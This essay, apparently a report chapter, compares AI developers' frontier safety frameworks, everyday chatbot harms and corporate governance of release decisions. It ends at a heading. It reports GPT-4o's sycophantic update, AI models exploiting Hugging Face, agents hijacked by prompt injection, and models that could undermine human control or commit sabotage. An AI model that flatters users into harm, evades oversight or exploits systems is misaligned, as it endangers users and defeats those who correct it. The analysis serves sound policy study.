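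The argument from context is partly right, because whether a general-purpose model discriminates unlawfully in hiring depends on the job, the applicants and the country. But some bias is in the model before any customer uses it. The speech-recognition gap came from the limited range of speech in the data and tests, and many customers could each have rediscovered it separately. Microsoft doesn't leave the matter entirely to customers, and its central testing platform now includes benchmarks for the fair representation of people. However, a poor result on these benchmarks doesn't count as a frontier score and doesn't trigger the frontier framework's promise to pause.

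### One assistant on both tracks

Suppose Microsoft trains a large new model and uses it to build an assistant that writes code and gives health advice. The assistant must meet the core requirements for applications. It must also meet the requirements for agents, because it runs code without asking for approval at every step. The sensitive-interactions policy applies because the assistant remembers earlier conversations, and it needs a Sensitive Uses review because bad health advice could injure someone.

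Two real products illustrate the kind of questions the reviewers would ask. The first, Copilot Health, combines users' questions with their health records and wearable data. One concern was that its answers might not rest on credible sources, and another was that users leave out relevant details. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change the advice completely. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated it, as did members of the public. Microsoft released it first to a limited group of adults in the United States in May 2026.

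The invented assistant's coding side would be more like Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Cowork's reviewers worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document. Cowork asks for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. The invented assistant might need similar approval before deleting files or publishing code.

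The frontier track mostly covers the model, not the assistant. Suppose the model does well on software engineering and scientific reasoning, so testers assess it more deeply. They find that a person with modest skills could use it to chain together previously unknown software flaws and disrupt a power grid, so it scores high for cyberattacks. It scores medium for weapons because it offers some help, but only to experts. Microsoft restricts access to the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and tests it again. If the cyber score falls to medium, the model can go to executives for approval. If the score stays high, both the model and the assistant have to wait, even if the assistant gives good health advice.

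Now suppose the model scores low on every frontier risk, but the assistant gives worse advice to people who describe their symptoms in non-standard English. The frontier track offers no reason to hold the model back. Catching the problem depends on the Sensitive Uses review and on whether its testers included such people. The model's documentation might warn of bias, and the assistant's team could then ask their colleagues about it. An outside clinic that built a chatbot on the same model would have only the document and perhaps a support line.

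The review process would also change if Microsoft built the assistant on another developer's model without substantially retraining it. Microsoft's frontier framework covers its own model development, so the other company would be mainly responsible for testing the model for weapons and cyberattack risks. Microsoft would still review the health advice through its general track.

### Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

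The frontier frameworks that METR has compared commonly include capability thresholds, but the companies set them for different risks and attach different consequences to crossing them.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. Its main thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", are the levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without added mitigations. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Testers also watch for an earlier alert threshold, which is meant to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its release is acceptably safe.

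The new version adds a lower class, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. Google applies lighter requirements at this level, which so far covers only two kinds of capability. One is limited help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other is enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The change makes the boundary between catastrophic and other risks less abrupt, but only for the kinds of risk already in the frontier tier, so discrimination is still not tracked, however many people it affects.

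Other harms fall under different policies. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes rules on content and prohibited uses that cover child safety, sexual content, dangerous content and medical information. The company reviews model launches separately from application launches. In an outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the framework's new lower levels but called the governance section thin and noted how much still depends on Google's own judgement.

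Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, sets the bar for catastrophe higher. Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It has four thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.
- It could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon, one that might do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.
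- People rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- It could fully automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields that affect international security, with tests for now confined to AI research.

The last of these has proved hard to define, and Anthropic has revised it more than once. The threshold is crossed if models replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly involve automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if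 AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which Microsoft and Google both track, or for manipulation of the public. The same ability can therefore fall in one company's most demanding tier and outside another's. For concerns outside its scaling policy, such as these, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

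*Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes a separate framework that Anthropic uses for harm in general. Anthropic considers five kinds of impact (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and on individual autonomy) and weighs factors such as how likely a harm is, how many people it affects and how long it lasts. For example, the framework covers fraud committed with an agent that can operate banking software. It is broad enough to cover nearly everything the scaling policy omits, but it guides how Anthropic thinks about harms and doesn't set thresholds with fixed consequences.

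OpenAI and Meta published frameworks within months of each other in 2025 but chose which risks to cover in different ways. In its second Preparedness Framework, from April, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It removed persuasion from the list and left it to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. Both companies have since revised their rules, and Meta's successor document is its Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

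| Framework | Risks tracked | What triggers action | Where other harms go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Alert thresholds prompt closer study; tracked and critical levels require mitigation and a decision on the remaining risk | Content policies, prohibited-use policy and application reviews |
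| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development | Usage policies and rules for model behaviour |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Four thresholds call for stronger mitigations and arguments; some delays depend on competitors | Usage policy, research on societal impacts and the separate harms framework |
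| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | High risk bars release; critical risk stops development | Outside the framework, which covers catastrophic outcomes only |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only risk that appears in every row. For these weapons, a developer can describe the attacker, list the steps the attacker would struggle with, and test whether a model helps. Manipulation is much harder to describe in this way, and Google calls its own threshold for it "exploratory". Companies seem to choose risks for the frontier tier based on what they know how to test as well as what they fear most.

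### Weaker promises to pause

The frontier tier differs from ordinary product review mainly in the promise to stop if safeguards fall short. That promise has weakened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

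The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It must still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. If a rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

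This leaves out probably the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some merit, because the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. But it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its products, and any competitor could use it too. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it made the change. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition for delay applies. It has since added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

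Google also considers competitors' models. When it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may take into account whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If they are, releasing its own model adds little danger, because attackers could use the others anyway. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, they will all compare themselves to the weakest safeguards on the market. Google acknowledges the underlying problem and argues that some of its measures will benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

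Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers a review for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, largely from public documents. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and described the changes as "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so their grades are not neutral, but the text of Anthropic's policy confirms that it changed.

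Microsoft's framework still includes a provision for pausing that doesn't depend on what rivals do, although it considers what other tools already make possible when assessing a model's risk. The pause provision keeps the framework closer to the promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024.

A company can also pause releases without any rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay was for six weeks, to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei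 might extend it in January if progress was unsatisfactory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's steps as voluntary actions.

The delay doesn't clearly match any of the scaling policy's four thresholds, none of which is specifically about hacking. It shows that a company with a weaker written commitment can still stop. But Anthropic chose both the reason for the delay and its length, and outsiders have no published threshold for judging whether six weeks is enough.

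## Harms that fall between the tiers

People have come to serious harm through AI products whose models had not reached any capability threshold. These harms were too severe or widespread for a company to treat as routine product faults, but too ordinary for its frontier safety framework to cover. One of the seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticized this gap, objecting to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and calling the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The reviewer also found no discussion of how companies choose which risks to test for.

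The last criticism is unfair to OpenAI, which published its criteria for choosing risks in 2025, but those criteria leave out much of the harm that has occurred since.

### Manipulation, out of one framework and into others

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks in its original Preparedness Framework. Under the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk is net new if nobody could have produced the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.

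OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not discuss each criterion. It also said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in areas like politics.

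Google made the opposite decision five months later, on 22 September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google's reasoning still resembles OpenAI's. Google argues against very costly security for such a model because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI left persuasion out altogether for similar reasons.

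Google has also shown that manipulation is at least partly measurable. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told a model to manipulate people and compared the results with those of other groups, including one that used no AI. They tracked how participants behaved in simulated investments and which dietary supplements they preferred. The model was least effective on health, and success on one topic did not predict success on another. A single manipulation score would therefore mean little, and a useful threshold would probably have to be specific to a topic. These laboratory results may not carry over to real life, but Google now uses the same kind of evaluation on its models.

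Microsoft added harmful manipulation to its framework in February 2026. It describes the update as a clarification that reflects new regulatory requirements and outside feedback, and says that its operational policy did not change.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and Europe. The framework includes harmful manipulation among its four risks but sets no levels for it, on the ground that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. By the middle of 2026, all three companies had listed manipulation in at least one document, but only Google had defined a threshold for it, which it called exploratory.

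### Emotional reliance and self-harm

In the same month that OpenAI dropped persuasion, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that its release process had included no specific test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and that people in a small trial had liked the new version. It promised to consider blocking launches over such faults in behaviour.

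The Preparedness Framework did not apply to any of this because it measures dangerous abilities. Flattery is more of a tendency than an ability, and a more capable model could easily be less sycophantic.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, had died by suicide earlier that April, before the update. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI weakened its safeguards over time. OpenAI has denied liability. Other families have brought wrongful-death claims over chatbots, including some against Google. A company that waited for proof of causation would be slow to act, whatever the courts decide about any one death.

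One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute argued that in cases of suicide and psychosis, alignment may be working "too well". The model gives users the agreement they seem to want. If this is right, teaching models to follow instructions more faithfully won't fix the problem and could make it worse.

OpenAI's testing has changed a good deal since then. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes tests built from difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically no single message reveals what the user might do, so the model has to pick up the signs from the whole conversation. OpenAI also tests the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. It runs further tests for users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic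 role-play with these users or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships.

Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of these tests. But OpenAI chose the test cases because they were hard, and it cautions that the scores for younger users don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. A model could improve on every test and still harm more people because more people are using it. The Preparedness Framework doesn't attach a High or Critical level to a bad result on them.

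Microsoft addresses the problem by type of product. Its Sensitive Interactions Policy limits humanlike behaviour in chatbots that remember their users, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Microsoft has backed the policy with filters, planned responses to suicidal thoughts, age-based access and parental controls. It is also working with outside groups on shared tests of how chatbots handle a crisis. In nearly one in five health conversations with its Copilot assistant, someone is assessing their own symptoms.

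### Sexualised images and Meta's rules for minors

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute cited reports of "mass generation" of child sexual abuse material when they gave xAI a failing grade for current harms.

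xAI's own usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. What it lacked was effective enforcement inside the product. After an outcry, X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users, and then said that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothes. Editing a photograph is not a frontier capability, so no plausible set of capability thresholds would have caught this.

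In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's own internal rulebook permitted its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It later retrained its chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

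Meta's frontier framework did not address any of this because it covered only catastrophic outcomes. Meta's ordinary rules did address it, but they were wrong. Adding a new tier may therefore not fix the problem, because a company can write bad rules for that tier too.

### Hacking moves from forecast to present danger

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos was finding thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some runs cost less than $50.

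Unlike the other cases, hacking did cross a threshold at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then still in development. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards.

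OpenAI had already tightened its controls on training and testing after AI models other than Astra exploited Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework itself, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. OpenAI released the model two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first.

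The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but it is harder to say by how much, since the company went from its first public warning to release in under four weeks. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached that level, and it slowed the work instead of halting it.

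The same kind of ability did fall between the tiers at Anthropic, whose scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company restricted access to Mythos anyway, months before its November delay.

### The aggregation problem

Apart from hacking, these harms have roughly the same shape. Each event hurts one person or a few, there are a great many events, and no single one is large enough to set off a rule meant for catastrophes. The total harm is approximately

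*total harm = N × p × h*

where *N* is the number of conversations or images, *p* is the chance that one of them causes serious harm, and *h* is the size of that harm. Frontier frameworks mostly ask whether *h* could be enormous in a single event. A product reviewer mostly looks at *p* and *h* for a typical user. It's quite possible for both to do their jobs properly and for nobody to multiply by *N*.

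Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 10 billion conversations a year with a chatbot, and that one in 10 million contributes to a death. That makes 1,000 deaths a year. A reviewer who read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any that contributed to a death.

A company's definition of severe harm can miss such a total. OpenAI's governance framework gives the example of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". A thousand separate suicides would be a thousand incidents with one death each. The Preparedness Framework isn't limited to single incidents, so deaths spread over a year could in principle reach its threshold of thousands. However, it also requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, which could exclude these deaths. Each death is irreversible, but a company can change its product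 after the first few, so the later ones aren't inevitable.

This is a fair reason not to hold back a model in advance, but only if someone is counting the early deaths and has a duty to act on them.

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to the five cases, omitting plausibility because all five meet it. OpenAI has not published an assessment of this kind, and several entries are debatable.

| Case | Severe | Measurable before release | Net new since 2021 | Instantaneous or irremediable |
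|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Possibly, if it caused unrest or a health crisis | Partly, one topic at a time | Doubtful: propaganda is old, though AI makes it cheaper | Mostly slow, with time to respond |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | Only if someone adds up the deaths | Partly, with long test conversations | Arguable: few products in 2021 held such intimate conversations | Each death is, the total is not |
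| Sexualised images of real people | Grave distress, but probably below the bar | Easily | Partly: fakes existed but took more effort | Victims can rarely get every copy removed |
| Romantic chat with minors | Probably below the bar | Easily, with test accounts | Partly: adults could already groom children online | Harm may last, but the company can stop the next conversation |
| Advanced hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

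Fake nudes and romantic chat with children are the easiest cases to test, and they fall short of the criteria mainly on severity. Companies can't really argue that the science of testing for them is immature. That argument is more reasonable for manipulation, although OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is still a little odd. Its 2025 framework created Research Categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria. Persuasion seems a natural candidate, but OpenAI left it out while including nuclear risks and several kinds of autonomous behaviour.

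### Widening the catastrophic tier

The most direct remedy would be to include these harms in the frontier framework. A company would set a threshold for emotional reliance, for example, and would have to hold back any model that crossed it until safeguards improved.

The argument against this is that a framework covering every harm may lose its power to stop any release. The Critical level for hacking was hard to ignore because it was specific and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it. Engineers could gather evidence on whether Astra met the definition, and executives would have found it awkward to dismiss a positive result. If the same framework also covered flattery, bias and offensive images, almost every release would fail on something. The company would then have to halt releases constantly or get used to granting exceptions, and people who grant exceptions every month for flattery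 may find it easier to grant one for a weapons risk. OpenAI defends its high bar with a version of this argument, saying it set the bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

Microsoft reviews too many generative AI releases each year to give each one the kind of testing Astra received.

This argument is fairly persuasive, but it is mostly a prediction about how organisations behave, and the evidence for it is thin because Astra is only one release at one company. Google added manipulation to its framework without obviously weakening the rest of it, although that threshold is exploratory, so this is a weak test. OpenAI also withdrew the GPT-4o update within days even though no capability threshold required it, which counts against the idea that only a narrow catastrophic tier can stop a deployment.

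Widening a framework to cover more harms would achieve least where the framework is already weak. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework had no defined decision-making authority and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Adding sexualised images to the harms it covers would probably not have helped the women in the photographs.

It seems sensible to add a risk to the top tier only once testers can describe a route to severe harm and measure how close a model is to it. Manipulation might one day qualify on particular topics. A company can forbid romantic chat with minors without classifying it as a catastrophic risk.

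### A middle tier

A middle tier would have its own tests and its own power to hold back a release, with a lower bar for severity. Google's tracked levels are already a small middle tier. Neither manipulation nor hacking has a tracked level yet, though Google says it may add more. Microsoft's policy on sensitive interactions is another partial example, but it sorts cases by use instead of severity.

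For self-harm, OpenAI already has most of what such a rule would need, including long test conversations and a comparison with the previous model, but there seems to be no published rule for what happens when a model does badly. One simple rule would be that if a new version does significantly worse than the old one on self-harm or emotional reliance, the company holds the release until it has fixed the problem. The rule would also need an absolute minimum standard, or a company that started with a poor model could keep releasing poor ones.

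A rule like that might have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update if the tests had included sycophancy. It would have been more likely to catch Grok's image problem, since a tester could have asked Grok to undress a real person in a photograph and seen the result at once. It would have done little about Meta's rulebook if the people who approved it had also written the tests. A middle tier for children's safety probably needs reviewers from outside the product team, and perhaps from outside the company.

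Holding back a feature is also much less disruptive than holding back a model, because a company can switch off image editing, or teenagers' access to AI characters, and leave everything else running. This eases some of the worry about dilution, since nobody has to halt a frontier model over a fault in one product. But it adds another boundary to argue about, and a product team with a launch date will prefer the lighter tier whenever a case is unclear.

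### Counting harm across users

A company can use tests before release to estimate *p* under difficult conditions. These tests can't measure *N*, and they are a poor guide to *p* in everyday use. The remaining option is to estimate the total after release by sampling real conversations, measuring how often something goes wrong, and scaling up to all users.

Rare harms are hard to find by sampling conversations. A reviewer needs a random sample of about 30 million conversations (roughly three divided by the rate) to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one event that happens once in 10 million. Nobody can read that many, so software has to screen them first. If the software wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. It will also scan large numbers of private conversations, many of them about people's health or despair.

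Counting common warning signs makes more sense than counting deaths. A company could measure how often a chatbot fails to suggest help when a user mentions suicide, or how often it gives a teenager a romantic reply. These failures happen often enough to compare from month to month. A company could also give two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compare their failure rates. Random assignment helps because people in distress may seek out chatbots, so a high rate of distress among users doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. The trial has to measure harm rather than what users like, however. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update showed only that people liked being flattered.

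The total number of people harmed can mislead when companies use it to compare products. Suppose one chatbot has a billion users and seriously harms one in 10 million each year, while another has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million. The larger product harms 100 people a year and the smaller one harms 10, but the smaller one is ten times as dangerous to each user. The rate per user is better for judging whether a product is safe enough to offer, while the total is better for deciding how much to spend on making it safer.

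Counting failures, like testing for them, does nothing by itself. It would work best with a middle tier that required the company to restrict a feature if its failure rate after release rose above a set level. The frontier tier could then stay narrow. This approach would be far too slow for hacking, where even one successful attack on a power grid may be unacceptable, so that harm needs a threshold before release. It might have been enough for Grok. X eventually restricted the image tool while the rest of the chatbot kept running, and a rule based on the daily number of harmful images could have required it to do so earlier.

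## Who reviews and who decides

In a large company, the people who review the failure counts may not be the people who can act on them. The team that builds a chatbot knows it best but also wants to release it. Specialists who have doubts about the chatbot may be unable to delay the release. The executives who can delay it rely largely on what both groups tell them.

### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other companies divide this work using the "three lines" model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, the professional body that publishes the best-known version, distinguishes three roles below the board:

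- *Product and operations teams* (the first line) build and sell the product, and own the risks that come with it.
- *Risk specialists* (the second line) supply expertise, help to set rules, and monitor and challenge the product teams.
- *Internal auditors* (the third line) check independently whether the company is managing its risks properly, and report to the board.

If teenagers use a company's chatbot, for example, the product team would train it to avoid romantic replies and measure how often it fails. A child-safety specialist would set a maximum failure rate and question the team's tests. An auditor would check whether anyone had ever enforced that limit, and tell the board if nobody had.

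One team may hold more than one of these roles, for example by both building a product and challenging it. The IIA accepts that specialists are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to. Auditors must be fully independent, and they lose that independence over anything they help to decide. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that a chief risk officer reports on how much risk the company is running, while the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

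The IIA replaced its older paper on the Three Lines Model with a revised version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps the core structure and still bars auditors from taking on decision-making authority. Management therefore keeps the power to approve a release, under the board's oversight. Under the model, specialists have a duty to object but cannot veto a release.

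*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could use the three lines of defense model. At the time, neither the large technology companies nor the smaller AI labs appeared to have adopted it. The large companies' internal auditors often neglected AI's risks to society, and the labs usually had no internal auditors. Schuett also advised against giving the specialists' role to technical safety or ethics teams because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, but AI companies seem to have relied on these teams anyway.

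The model is attractive mainly because it can expose gaps in risk management. A risk may go unmanaged because it is too diffuse to belong to anyone, because two teams each assume the other is handling it, or because the person in charge lacks the time or expertise. Emotional reliance on chatbots could easily go unmanaged for the first reason. Closing these gaps requires some duplicated work, which Schuett thinks is worthwhile, particularly for catastrophic risks.

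There is little evidence that the model works. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and 75 per cent of respondents in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest was a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which suggested that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics point out that companies often reward product staff for profit, that specialists can be too close to those staff or know too little to challenge them, and that when several people are in charge, none of them may take responsibility. Specialists may also not realise that they see only what the product team chooses to show them.

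### Who can stop a frontier model

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute compared who advises, who decides and who checks at each company, using evidence up to 3 June. Its reviewers graded the safety frameworks partly on this basis, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend holding back a model, but the company's leadership decides whether to follow that advice. The group, whose members come from several parts of the company, reviews evidence about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then advises leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient. In 2025, for example, it concluded that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had reached the High threshold and needed safeguards before release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decision or order a change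 of course.

The index recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. The worry is reasonable, because the executives who may reject a warning also want to release the product. But a group that could block releases would no longer be an adviser, and it would need to be accountable to someone for its own mistakes. The board committee already provides part of the remedy. It belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it oversees safety across OpenAI. Its likely weakness is a lack of information, because, as Schuett notes, outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. One compromise would be to let leadership override the group only in writing, with a copy to the committee.

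At Anthropic, a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions on developing and deploying models under the company's scaling policy, reviews major contracts, and decides what the policy means when it is unclear. The chief executive still makes the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer in October 2024. Employees who think the officer has broken the policy can complain to a board member.

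The board shares oversight with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. Both bodies receive the company's risk reports and the decisions based on them, but only after the chief executive and the officer have approved them. The Future of Life Institute could not tell whether either body has a veto. The one clear exception is that both must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead largely because its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. An extra check seems right here, since a company that wants to release a model will find this argument the most tempting.

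Google's arrangements are harder to follow. An earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might approve its plans for dealing with a dangerous model: Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, its AGI Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The current version refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Google's February 2026 report describes two other bodies. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. The AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

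The forum and the Futures Council were therefore both active in early 2026. Google has not explained what happened to the three older councils. They may have closed or merged, or the general phrase may still cover them. The Futures Council does not look like a simple replacement for the AGI Safety Council. It also discusses scientific "moonshots" and how to spread AI's benefits, and it can only make recommendations, whereas the older framework listed the Safety Council among the bodies that could approve a plan.

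The index found it unclear which body at Google could halt a release independently of the executives, and called for a dedicated risk executive and an independent audit. The Launch Review forum is a partial answer, because it approves releases and can presumably refuse them. But in its description, Google doesn't say who sits on the forum or whether an executive can overrule it.

At Meta, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can demand more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve a model. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so nobody in this arrangement is well placed to challenge that officer. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but their reports go to both officials and an internal governance team. Meta's framework uses the term "lines of defense" to describe the board's oversight but gives the board no stated power over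 a release.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides on release | Who can step in | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Outside auditors, for security controls |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare and comment on risk reports | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Board and Trust, when the case rests on competitors' risks | Outside reviewers, for procedure |
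| Google DeepMind | AGI Futures Council, on long-term matters | Launch Review forum | Unclear | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research, product and specialist reviewers | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board oversees, with no stated veto | Nobody named |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Auditing is the weakest part of these arrangements, though six companies have since promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a risk report without judging whether its conclusions were correct.

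Most of these powers concern releases, and a decision at release may come too late for some risks. Employees can use a new model widely before any customer does, and a model that resists control or leaks secrets is already dangerous then. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use. It said some of this testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

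### Power over everyday harms

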